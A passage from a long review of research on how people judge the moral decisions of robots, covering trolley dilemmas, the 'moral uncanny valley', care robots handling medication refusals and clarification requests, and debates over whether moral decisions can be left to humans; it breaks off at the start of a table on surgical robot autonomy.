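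In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the train alone than for diverting it, but blamed the human and the humanoid robot more for diverting it. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce this asymmetry. In a third, with 423 people, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks. That experiment came closer to reproducing it.

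The evidence that the drawings caused the difference is weak. A p value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really none, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human (p = 0.014) and the humanoid robot did not. But comparing the two robots directly gave p = 0.11, so chance could explain the gap. The asymmetry also disappeared when the text drew more attention to the miner who would die.

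Takanori Komatsu had not found the same pattern in an earlier Japanese study, which used somewhat different methods. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) tried again in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, using a closely matched translation. They tested the side-rail story in Japan, then the chute story in both Japan and the United States. The table shows the average blame participants assigned on a slider from none to the most possible.

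| Experiment | Human acts | Human stands by | Robot acts | Robot stands by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, side rail, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, side rail, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

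In the last two rows, people still blamed the robot more for acting than for standing by. In all four rows, standing by protected a robot from blame less than it protected a human. In the last experiment, the Japanese participants blamed a robot clearly more than a human for standing by, but the difference among the American participants was not significant on its own.

The robot figures in the last row also leave out 151 of the 703 people who judged a robot, because they denied that it had moral capacities or blamed its designers instead. Malle and Scheutz had found that such people often set the blame slider to zero. If all 151 had done so, including them would cut the robot's blame for standing by from 23.7 to about 18.6, and its blame for acting from 42.4 to about 33.3. The asymmetry would remain, but it would look less like harshness towards robots that stand by and more like leniency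 towards robots that kill someone to save others.

People also do not simply want robots to be more utilitarian than humans. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people in total, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and war, and found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine. Several studies cited in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* also suggest that people want self-driving cars and human drivers to make similar choices in accidents.

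### Four faces, the same decisions

Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, and his colleagues combined trolley dilemmas with the uncanny valley. In two experiments that they published in 2021, each participant saw one of four agents beside the text:

- an ordinary man
- Asimo, a Honda robot that is plainly a machine
- Sonny, the android from the film *I, Robot*
- "iClooney", a picture of Sonny blended with a human face.

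Earlier tests had found the man and Asimo not creepy, Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy. Each participant read several dilemmas in which the agent made either only utilitarian or only deontological decisions, and rated how moral each decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The decisions were the same whichever picture appeared beside them.

In the first experiment, 150 people at a public library in Espoo, Finland, rated decisions in three dilemmas. The second was online, with 398 people and four dilemmas. In both, participants rated the decisions of Sonny and iClooney, taken together, lower than those of the man and Asimo. Laakasuo's team used the term "moral uncanny valley" for this tendency to judge the same decision as less moral when an eerie, humanlike robot makes it. The team described its results as a first indication, but the University of Helsinki's public announcement,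 *The appearance of robots affects our perception*, presented them less cautiously.

The p values for the valley were 0.02 in the library and 0.003 online. Yet in the library, the usual overall tests found no significant difference between the agents or between the two kinds of decision. Both results can be right, because they come from different tests. An overall test checks whether the four averages differ in any way at all. A contrast test checks for one particular pattern, so it can pick up a smaller effect if that pattern is the right one. For the valley, the contrast was:

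C = (man + Asimo) − (Sonny + iClooney)

Each name stands for that agent's average rating. If appearance made no difference, C would be close to zero, but it was 1.37 in the library and 0.81 online. Half of C is the gap between the average ordinary agent and the average eerie one, about 0.7 points in the library and 0.4 online. Online participants also rated deontological decisions 1.1 points higher than utilitarian ones, so the decision affected their ratings much more than the agent's appearance did.

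A positive C does not prove that there is a valley. All the invented averages below give a C of 0.8.

| Pattern | Asimo | Sonny | iClooney | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both eerie robots do worse | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Only the man does better | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Only Asimo does better | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Only Sonny does worse | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only the first row shows the valley that Laakasuo's team describes. The team's other findings fit that valley, since people found the man's and Asimo's decisions about equally acceptable, and iClooney's not significantly less moral than Sonny's. But iClooney is creepier than Sonny, so if creepiness lowers ratings, people should have rated its decisions lower than Sonny's. The team suggests that people may have reacted to not knowing what kind of thing they were looking at, rather than to creepiness.

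The library experiment was too small to be reliable. Four agents and two kinds of decision made eight groups of about 19 people each, fewer than the recommended minimum of 30 that the team cites. If the true value of C is 0.81, as in the online experiment, an experiment this imprecise would find a significant valley less than 30 per cent of the time, and usually only when chance had exaggerated it. This may be why the library figure was so much higher.

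The online experiment is better evidence because it had about 50 people in each group, but more participants do not make up for having so few robots. Both experiments relied on the same two eerie pictures, one of which was made from the other. The team doubts that recognising Sonny from the film affected the results, because iClooney received similar ratings. But iClooney has half of Sonny's face, so the similar ratings are only partly reassuring.

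### A valley for one decision and a hill for the other

Laakasuo's preregistered follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), used full-body photographs of four real robots and a person. It had 624 online participants, about 62 for each combination of agent and decision. Participants first rated how creepy and how moral the agent looked, and how much of a mind it seemed to have. They then judged its decisions in dilemmas where it was directly involved in the harm. In the best known of these, the agent can stop a trolley only by pushing someone off a footbridge.

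People approved of utilitarian decisions less when a creepy robot made them, which is the expected valley (p = 0.04). Deontological decisions produced the reverse, a hill, with more approval when a creepy robot made them (p = 0.02). The two patterns largely cancelled out, so appearance had no significant effect overall. Nobody had predicted the hill, and it conflicts with the 2021 online experiment, in which the effect of appearance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of decision.

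Perhaps people prefer a creepy robot to do nothing. They might be especially alarmed when a robot that already looks wrong pushes someone off a bridge, and relieved when it stays still. If so, eeriness would make people warier of a robot's physical actions without discrediting its moral judgement in general.

The robot that contributed most to both patterns was one that *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes as very mechanical-looking. People found it creepy, though less so than the humanlike android. It doesn't fit a moral uncanny valley, because Mori's valley is for things that look almost human, so something else about this robot may have put people off.

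The researchers then tested whether creepiness or perceived mind could explain the patterns. They adjusted the ratings statistically to compare the agents as if participants had found them all equally creepy, or had credited them all with equal minds. The table shows the size of each pattern in the version of the analysis that included a fifth dilemma, about euthanasia. The contrast used more complicated weights than in 2021, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

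| Adjustment | Valley for utilitarian decisions | Hill for deontological decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 (p = 0.03) | 1.17 (p = 0.02) |
| Creepiness | 0.74 (p = 0.17) | 1.40 (p < 0.01) |
| Perceived mind | 0.99 (p = 0.05) | 1.27 (p = 0.01) |

After the adjustment for creepiness, the valley was no longer significant, and the hill was slightly larger. Adjusting for perceived mind changed little. The adjustment for creepiness removed only about a third of the valley, so these results don't establish that creepiness causes the valley and perceived mind does not. The remaining 0.74 is too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or 0.99. With simple weights like those of 2021, the unadjusted valley is about a third of a point on the seven-point scale.

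One exploratory analysis bears on Bendel's idea that disappointment makes people uneasy. The researchers took each participant's first impression of how moral the agent was and subtracted the rating of its decision, so a positive score meant that the agent fell short of the first impression. The human who sacrificed someone disappointed people most. People expected little of the creepiest robot, and when it made the same choice, their ratings did not differ significantly from those expectations. Disappointment and eeriness therefore did not go together here. This evidence is only tentative, because the analysis compares a general impression of character with a judgment of one decision, and these differ even when rated on the same scale.

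### A null result and some misprints

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* also reports an experiment with 221 people in Espoo, again in a public library. Participants saw computer-generated faces, ranging from a robot through two blends to a human, and the researchers found no uncanny valley in their moral judgements. The researchers had half expected this because the same faces had not produced an ordinary uncanny valley in earlier tests, and faces that are not eerie cannot affect moral judgement through eeriness.

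But the result doesn't rule out a valley for such faces. The contrast was 0.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.53 to 0.82, which just includes the contrast of 0.81 from the 2021 online experiment. The participants' ratings of utilitarian and deontological decisions did not differ significantly either. That difference was very large in both online experiments, so 221 people should have been enough to detect it. The 2021 library experiment also failed to find it, so visitors to Finnish libraries may judge these dilemmas differently from people who take online surveys.

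The printed figures are also a problem. For the 221 people, the article gives a scale reliability of 0.75, an average rating of 4.16 and a standard deviation of 1.46. These are the same figures as for the 150 people in the 2021 library experiment, who rated three dilemmas instead of four. All three figures are very unlikely to match to two decimal places by coincidence. The most innocent explanation is that someone reused an old sentence and forgot to change the numbers. But readers cannot tell whether there are other mistakes, so the null result should carry little weight until the researchers explain the match.

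Other slips in the article seem harmless. In the simple-weight version, it reports the same test statistic, F = 4.58, for the valley and the hill, but different p values. The hill's confidence interval implies an F of about 5.4, which agrees with the hill's reported p value of 0.02, so the conclusion still holds.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* recommends that other research groups repeat its experiments, particularly the one with photographs. A PubMed search for work from 2024 onwards found no independent replication, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The most closely related study, *When a feature becomes a bug*, had participants make their own moral decisions about what to do to robots with more or less humanlike faces, rather than judge a robot's choices. The robots' appearance had only limited effects on these decisions. Stable differences between the participants, such as how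 readily they attribute human qualities to things, predicted the decisions much better.

### Looks and behaviour

Bendel suspects that limited moral skill makes a robot uncanny, but even a well-replicated moral uncanny valley would not show this. In these experiments, researchers vary the robot's looks, keep its decision the same, and ask participants to rate how moral the decision is. To test Bendel's idea, they would have to keep the robot's looks the same, vary how well it handles a moral situation, and ask people how eerie they find the robot.

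The robots in the dilemmas also understand the situation perfectly and carry out one of two decisions that thoughtful people have defended for decades. By contrast, the robot that announced a quiz while a woman was crying over her husband's watch failed to recognize that it had a decision to make. The people who rated the trolley decisions were reading about strangers, with a picture beside the text, whereas the woman's daughter had known the robot for weeks and had begun to trust it.

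## How do people react when a care robot handles a moral situation badly?

Two research teams have asked more than 2,000 people in total to judge how a human or robot nurse responds when a patient refuses medicine. This is a more realistic problem for a medical robot than a runaway trolley. In both teams' experiments, participants thought better of a robot that accepted the refusal than of one that overruled it. In some stories but not others, they judged a human nurse less harshly than a robot for overruling the patient.

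### Medicine by force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, uses a story set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it, but Lena knows that it isn't absolutely necessary. Lena is a 35-year-old woman in some versions and an advanced robot in others. Lena either obeys and forces the patient to take the medicine, or disobeys and lets the patient refuse.

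Each participant read one version and rated how much they agreed with ten statements about the nurse's action, such as that it was necessary, morally right or inhumane. The team turned the answers into an approval score from 1 to 7.

The first experiment took place at a public library in Espoo. Participants scored the robot nurse 0.97 points lower than the human nurse for using force, but the two scores did not differ significantly when the nurse let the patient refuse. Three more experiments repeated the story, each with one further change.

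| Where | People analysed | What else changed | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | The nurse is good at the job, or makes constant mistakes | 0.58 if good, 0.68 if not |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | The patient is unchanged the next day, or dies | 0.56 if unchanged, 0.70 if dead |
| Online | 500 | The doctor is a human or an AI system | About 0.7 |

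The last figure is an estimate. The article prints 1.44, which is more likely to be the sum of the gaps under the human doctor and the AI doctor than the difference between two averages. That would make the average gap 0.72. If 1.44 were the difference between two averages, the ratings would have to be about twice as spread out as in the other experiments to produce the reported test result. The abstract also gives a total of 2,150 participants, but the separate experiments recruited 2,103, and the team excluded 219 of these from the second experiment.

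These slips don't undermine the main result, which held both in libraries and online, and in both Finnish and English. A further experiment with 403 students found the same pattern. It also varied how much colleagues liked the nurse. In the unpopular version, the robot's batteries constantly needed recharging.

The meaning of this result is less certain, because in every version the nurse who respects the patient also disobeys the doctor. Participants may have been defending patient autonomy, or they may have liked a robot that questions a bad order. A version in which the doctor says to leave the patient alone and the nurse uses force anyway would separate these explanations. The wording also differs slightly, since the human nurse "decides" to use force while the robot "calculates" that this is better, which could make the robot sound colder before it acts. Because participants knew that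 the patient could manage without the medicine, the experiments don't show how they would judge a robot that forced someone to take a life-saving drug.

Participants were willing to accept a disobedient robot. In the experiment with the AI doctor, the nurse they liked most was a robot that defied the doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues compare this result with earlier research on a missile strike, in which people blamed a military robot less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch.

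### When the patient dies the next day

The Helsinki experiment tested whether people judge a robot by events it did not control, a tendency psychologists call moral luck. Half of the participants read that the patient died the next day after "a sudden bout of sickness", and the others read that the patient's health had not changed. The nurse made the same decision with the same information in both cases.

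The patient's death lowered approval of the nurse's decision. For forced medication, approval fell by 0.60 points when the nurse was a robot and by 0.46 when she was human, though the drop for the human nurse narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall, the death did not lower approval significantly more for robots than for humans. The robot that used force scored lower than the human who did so, whether the patient lived or died.

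The team meant the death to be unrelated to the medicine but didn't state this in the story. The story opens with a warning that patients may be in danger if the nurse ignores the doctor's instructions. A reader might then reasonably suspect that an unmedicated patient died for lack of the medicine, or wonder whether a forced dose had been harmful. Some of the apparent moral luck could therefore be a judgement about risk. Each version also had only about 33 participants, too few to detect a small difference between robots and humans.

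### Why force may seem worse from a robot

Laakasuo and colleagues also had an anthropologist read the story to 30 residents of nine care homes in southern Finland. Their average age was 80, and they heard only the version in which the robot uses force. Aversion and fear were among the most common reactions, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened. Many residents focused so much on this loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. A few who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything.

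When the interviewer asked participants to imagine a human nurse instead, they disagreed about whether that would be better. Some thought it would be worse, because a person would knowingly overrule the patient. Many others said a human nurse could at least explain herself or ask the doctor what the order meant. An 85-year-old man said he would rather trust another person, "who's a mammal like me".

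If people object partly because nobody can reason with the robot, better moral judgement might not remove the objection, since a robot could make the right decision and still leave the patient with no one to argue with. Letting the patient talk to the doctor before anyone used force might help more, but the residents did not hear a version in which the robot did this.

### Insisting without force

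Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, removed the use of force from the story. Lena, again either a human nurse or a robot, looks after a woman at home who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then says either that she respects the woman's decision or that the woman will have to take it. Each of the 524 participants, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, read one of the eight resulting versions. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, with the human and the robot combined.

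| Measure | Lena respects the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the one for warmth was by far the largest. The difference in trust depended on Lena's explanation. When she explained the benefits, participants trusted her more if she insisted than if she gave way (5.54 against 5.01). When she explained the harm, they trusted her equally in both cases.

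Unlike the Finnish team, Soares and colleagues found no significant difference in how acceptable people considered the robot and the human. Judging by their averages, both scored about 4.5 for insisting. The small margin of error makes a gap as large as the Finnish ones unlikely, although the two teams' scales were not identical.

Force is the most obvious explanation. A woman whose nurse tells her that she has to take a tablet can still refuse to swallow it. In a survey by Vanderelst and Willems, cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, people's objections to a care robot also varied with whether it repeated its request or gave the medicine by force. But the two sets of experiments differed in other ways. One patient was in involuntary treatment and the other was at home, and only the Finnish nurse had to disobey a doctor to respect the refusal.

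### No decision wins on every measure

It is hard to design a robot from public ratings because people rated the robot as warmer when it accepted refusals, but as more competent and trustworthy when it insisted. The difference in warmth is about five times as large as the difference in competence, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh warmth against competence.

The moral acceptance scale included statements that Lena was sympathetic and nice, so it partly measured warmth again. Its agreement with the warmth ratings is therefore weaker support for accepting the refusal than it seems.

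The popularity of a robot's behavior is also a poor reason for it to overrule someone. The woman in the story can make her own decisions, so she is entitled to refuse, even if the robot would look more capable by insisting. Only about one in nine participants had ever needed care, and people who depend on a robot every day may value these qualities differently.

Both versions of Lena also fail to ask what makes the medicine unpleasant, which would be the most useful response. If the woman hates the taste, her pharmacist may have it in capsules. A robot that found this out might seem both warm and competent, and the woman might take the medicine.

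### A question that sounds like agreement

A robot can also handle a moral situation badly through what it says, even if it then acts correctly. Suppose a visitor on a ward with two patients asks the robot to read out "her test results". The robot can't tell which woman he means, so it asks whether he wants Mrs Costa's results or Mrs Lind's. It will refuse once he answers, because neither woman has agreed to share her results. But the question has already given him and both patients good reason to think that the robot was about to tell him.

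Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, trace this problem to the order of steps in a robot's software. A typical dialogue system asks for clarification as soon as it finds that a word could refer to more than one thing. It doesn't check whether what the person asked for is permissible until it has the answer.

A care robot's clarifying question can imply something it wasn't programmed to convey. Suppose a visitor asks the robot to read a patient's results, and it asks whether the visitor means Mrs Costa or Mrs Lind. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people in a conversation normally expect one another to be relevant and to ask for no more information than they need. A robot that would refuse either way doesn't need to know which woman the visitor means, so asking implies that it would agree for at least one of them. If it then refuses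 to read Mrs Costa's results, the visitor may still believe that it would have read Mrs Lind's.

Jackson and Williams report that, in their earlier experiments, such exchanges made people more convinced that the robot considered the act permissible and also led them to see the act as more permissible themselves. The second effect is more worrying on a ward, where a robot that would never break a rule might still weaken the staff's respect for it.

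Their remedy is to check every possible meaning before the robot speaks:

1. The robot lists the actions that the request could mean.
2. It simulates each one in a copy of its model of the world. If an action is forbidden or impossible, it records why.
3. If no action is left, it refuses and gives its reasons. If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it. If several are left, it asks which the person wants and mentions only those.

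This way, the robot never offers a choice between two things it would refuse to do. In a hospital, it needs more care when only one permitted action remains. If a relative says "give her the tablet" and the robot is allowed to give only one of two tablets, it would assume the relative meant that one and hand it over. Jackson and Williams recognise that the robot should wait for confirmation where a wrong guess could do serious damage. Giving reasons can also cause trouble. If the robot explained that Mrs Costa had forbidden her family to see her results, it would reveal something she might have wanted to keep private.

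To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video of an office worker who tells a humanoid robot to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought the robot was more intelligent and its answer more appropriate. They were also less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible.

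They considered the theft less permissible themselves, but the evidence for this was weaker. The Bayes factor was 18.7, meaning the ratings were 18.7 times as likely if the refusal had this effect as if it had none. The Bayes factor for what people thought the robot believed was over 12,000.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding the question, because the refusal also stated the rule against stealing. A third video, in which the robot said only that it couldn't help, would separate the two effects. The participants also knew beforehand that stealing is wrong. A patient who isn't sure whether she may have an extra tablet might take more notice of what the robot's question seems to imply.

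### Refusing without scolding

A robot can be right to refuse a request and still refuse tactlessly. Jackson and Williams mention earlier work in which people liked a robot less if the politeness of its refusal did not match the seriousness of the request. Their own robot announces that something is a "forbidden action", which may be suitable for a thief but would be cruel to a man begging for morphine. They left open whether the robot should adjust its wording to the seriousness of the request.

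A misplaced rebuke could also take away one of the advantages that people see in robots. If a robot told a man with diabetes that he ought to be ashamed of asking for cake, he might prefer one that gave no opinions. Smoła and colleagues asked Polish interviewees about robots in several hospital jobs, including registration. One preferred a robot to some of the clinic staff because "it wouldn't give its opinion". Others thought that a robot would make washing and changing less stressful for an older person, and that it would never lose its temper.

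Some people do want robots to recognise wrongdoing. One participant in the Swedish survey by Nääs and colleagues wrote that a teaching robot would need enough morality to stop people from using it to harm others. The survey also asked how much people wanted a robot to be able to praise moral actions and disapprove of immoral ones, but it averaged the answers with those about planning, reasoning and similar abilities. So although the averages were high for most robots, between 69 and 76 out of 100, they don't show that people would welcome a robot's disapproval, especially of their own actions.

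### What care workers and the public fear

Care workers often rate robots favourably when they see them working well. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people with experience of healthcare work or ties to the sector, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four robots: one that delivers supplies, one that lifts patients into bed, one that measures vital signs, and an exoskeleton that helps people walk. Average ethical ratings ranged from 5.8 to 6.5 out of 7.

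Participants rated the lifting and monitoring robots as slightly less ethical than the other two, by at most 0.35 points. The videos showed the robots doing their jobs properly, so the ratings provide little evidence of how care workers would react to a moral failure.

In their written comments, they worried that a robot might drop a patient or deliver the wrong drug, and several asked who would then be responsible. They also wanted staff to be able to intervene. Many in both groups doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was and could become frightened or distressed. A robot on these wards would need considerable moral skill, and its explanations would be least likely to help there.

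People who approve of a robot don't always intend to use it. Participants in Mexico and Chile gave the delivery robot higher overall ratings than those in the United States, but they were less likely to expect to use it (3.7 against 4.9 out of 7). The gap in expected use could reflect which hospitals can afford such robots as much as what people think of them.

People can condemn a robot's decision without holding the robot responsible for it. About two thirds of the Finnish care home residents blamed the supervising doctor or the programmer for the forced medication, and many insisted that the robot was not responsible. In the experiment by Soares and colleagues, participants held the robot less responsible than the human nurse (3.30 against 4.44), whichever decision it made. One of the Swedish participants wrote that "individuals" who cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions.

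Emotional coldness also came up when one of Smoła and colleagues' interviewees imagined a hospital where someone is dying and the robot "does what it can and flies on". This resembles the robot that announces a quiz while a woman is crying. But the interviewee described a soulless machine, not one that had shown some moral skill and then failed to show more.

### Has anyone tested Bendel's conjecture?

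Bendel conjectures that a machine with very limited moral skills may disappoint people and therefore seem uncanny. A study by Jackson and Williams offers some indirect support for the idea that such a machine disappoints people. Participants thought a robot that asked which cash box to steal was less intelligent than one that refused, and they found its response less appropriate. Poor handling of a moral request can therefore lower people's opinion of a robot, but Jackson and Williams did not ask participants what they had expected beforehand.

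The experiment with 981 people comes closer, because Laakasuo and colleagues varied how well the nurse did the job. Participants approved less of decisions by a nurse who made constant mistakes. They also preferred by 0.35 points that an incompetent human nurse obey the doctor, but had no such preference for an incompetent robot. The team concludes that competence affects how people judge humans but not robots. That goes too far, since incompetence did not lower approval significantly more for humans than for robots. The larger problem for Bendel's purposes is that the story described general clumsiness instead of limited moral skill, and the team measured approval instead of eeriness.

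The evidence for the second half is much weaker. Insisting on the medicine made Lena seem far less warm whether Lena was a human nurse or a robot, so this looks like an ordinary reaction to an unsympathetic decision. An uncanny valley effect should occur only with machines or other almost human figures. The Finnish residents also mostly feared losing control, and some would have found a human nurse more disturbing.

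People who do call robots unsettling often object instead to the idea of robots having feelings. In the Swedish survey, 46 of the 84 people whose comments Nääs and colleagues analysed wanted robots without feelings, and many described a robot with feelings or consciousness as unnecessary and frightening. This fits Gray and Wegner's explanation that machines are eerie when they seem able to feel. The comments about morality mainly concerned whose values a robot would follow and who would answer for its decisions.

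Bendel's conjecture is still plausible, but there is better evidence that people disapprove of and distrust a robot that handles a moral situation badly than that they find it eerie. No published experiment appears to vary a robot's moral skill and measure how eerie people find it, though one could have been missed because the research is spread across robotics, psychology and nursing.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Participants could watch a plain robot spend an afternoon with the woman who asks about Peter. Each would see one of four versions, all with the same robot and the same voice.

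| Version | She asks when Peter is coming | She cries over his watch | She refuses a tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral skill | It announces the quiz | It announces the quiz | It repeats the reminder |
| One skill | It asks her about Peter | It announces the quiz | It repeats the reminder |
| Two skills | It asks her about Peter | It drops the quiz and stays with her | It repeats the reminder |
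| Three skills | It asks her about Peter | It drops the quiz and stays with her | It asks why and tells a nurse |

Participants would say what they expected of the robot after the first scene and rate how eerie it seemed at the end. They would rate their disappointment, trust and anger separately, so that the researchers would not mistake these for eeriness. If Bendel is right, the robot with one skill should seem the eeriest, especially to people who expected the most of it. If Gray and Wegner are right, eeriness should rise with each added skill, because the robot would seem to feel more. Similar ratings for all four versions would count against both predictions.

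The researchers would also need a robot whose mistake has no moral importance, such as one that correctly answers a hard quiz question and then gets the day of the week wrong. If people found this robot just as eerie, the cause would be uneven ability in general, not partial moral skill.

Researchers need more participants to detect a smaller effect. For the usual 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference between two versions, they need about 15.7/d² people per version, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. They would need about 63 people per version to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 175 per version, or 700 for all four, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

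Jackson and Williams used videos because it would have been unethical to make participants ask for something they believed to be immoral. It would also be wrong to make a woman with dementia cry to find out whether a robot notices, so a first experiment could film actors and show the videos to family carers. This would not capture the trust that builds up over weeks with a robot, so if the videos did produce the effect, the next step would be to follow families who already had such a robot at home and ask them about mistakes it made in everyday use.

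## Can the moral decisions be left to people?

A manufacturer worried that a partly moral robot would unsettle customers could leave the moral skills out. Engineers would make the robot safe, and doctors, nurses and relatives would decide what the patient should get. Several ethicists recommend this approach. It works well while someone is in the room, but it is harder when the robot has to recognise when a person is needed.

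### Safe robots instead of moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two ethicists of technology, made a well-known case for safe tools in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They examined the reasons others had given for building machines that reason about morality without a person's input, and found none good enough.

They mainly argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt somebody, so its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency phone calls, estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on its estimate, but the human operator makes the decision. Machines that can injure people don't necessarily have a moral role either. Engineers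 put sensors in lift doors and guards on lawnmowers without trying to make either machine reason morally.

Bendel sees complexity as the main obstacle to moral machines, but some machine ethicists see it as a reason to build them. They argue that if engineers can't predict what a complicated robot will do, the robot needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such a robot works. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its unpredictability is harmless because it only plays Go. They also think it is inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and then ask the public to trust it.

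Restricting the setting is good advice for a robot that carries supplies, and a few fixed rules are also enough when the task is narrow. The advice is less useful in a private home, where the person with dementia decides what happens during the night.

Safety features may not be enough. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breath test in her car stops the engine from starting. They use the example to show how hard it is for a machine to judge whether someone is misusing it. But the breath test is an ordinary safety device of the kind they recommend, and it traps her because it can't recognise an exception. Although the car does no moral reasoning, an engineer had already made the moral choice for every driver.

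They conclude that companies should stop selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics until someone offers better reasons for them, and that people should call the others "safe robots". The disagreement is partly about words. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists who wrote a joint response, also count machines merely "designed to avoid unethical consequences" as artificial moral agents, so by their definition a safe robot is already a modest kind of artificial moral agent.

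### Which parts of care need a person?

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) had earlier proposed a less sweeping division of the work. They would let robots take over the goal-directed parts of care and leave the rest to people. Goal-directed activities, such as driving to work, are done for a result outside the activity, while the point of practice-oriented ones, such as having a drink with friends, lies largely in doing them.

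Some care activities are hard to classify because they can be both a physical task and part of the relationship between patient and carer. Lifting a patient out of bed moves her to a wheelchair, but it is also when she learns to trust her carer, and when the carer looks her in the eye and notices how she is. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both descriptions legitimate. They would mostly let patients at home choose, because some would rather have a machine that lets them get up without help and others would miss the company. They add that a patient has no real choice if economic pressure makes human help unavailable.

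Sometimes the moral part of a task is easier to separate from the rest. On a children's cancer ward, nurses collect urine to test it for the toxic remains of chemotherapy. The toxic remains can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical "wee-bot" that would collect the sample from the toilet. A nurse would first have to confirm to the robot that she was there, and afterwards she would decide what happened to the sample. The robot would handle the urine, and the nurse would stay responsible for the child.

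Other nursing ethicists, Connie Ulrich and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, take a firmer position, arguing in a 2026 article for the *Hastings Center Report* that moral agency in nursing must stay human. According to *A $2.7 billion robotic nurse industry is rising* (2026), they say AI lacks sentience, intentionality and accountability, and compare it to a "moral zombie" that produces the right words without meaning them. They worry more that nurses will gradually stop questioning the software's output than that hospitals will suddenly replace nurses. They want nurses to help design these systems, and hospitals to disclose when AI has written a summary or suggested a treatment.

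This is a good argument against letting a machine make the final decision about a dying patient. It doesn't show that the machine needs no moral skills, since it is useful for a robot to notice that a patient is frightened even if it then fetches a nurse. According to the summary, the article also hardly discusses understaffed wards, where there may be nobody to take the robot's place.

### Who decides at two in the morning?

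In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins that safety can't settle every case. A robot can avoid pushing anyone into a river and still let someone drown. A triage robot, which decides whom staff should treat first, has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. A robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take her medicine even though she has the right to refuse. Formosa and Ryan think robots may need to make moral judgements in such cases, but only where leaving the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

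The answer depends mainly on how often a robot must make a moral decision with no time to consult a person. Formosa and Ryan's favourite example, a self-driving car about to crash, makes this look more common than it may be in care. A care robot usually has minutes. The man who begged for morphine at two in the morning could wait briefly while the robot found a doctor, who should make that decision.

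The robot still has to do something while the patient waits. It can stay with him and keep looking for help, or it can log the call and return to its charger. Both options are safe and leave the prescription to a doctor, but only the first is of any use to him for the next half hour.

Deciding when to call someone is also a moral decision. If the robot wakes the daughter whenever her mother gets out of bed, the daughter will be exhausted within a week, and her mother will lose the freedom to walk around her own house. If it waits until her mother opens the front door, the call may come too late. Even the rule "when in doubt, call" requires a judgment about how much doubt justifies disturbing someone. The Andersons' robot EthEl needed a score for the patient's autonomy before it could decide to notify a supervisor.

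### How independent are surgical robots?

The view that people can keep the moral decisions should be easiest to defend in surgery. A surgeon is normally present, the patient has agreed to a particular operation, and Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe name surgery as a typical goal-directed activity. How much the surgeon still decides depends on the robot's autonomy, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues divided into six levels in 2017.

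| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
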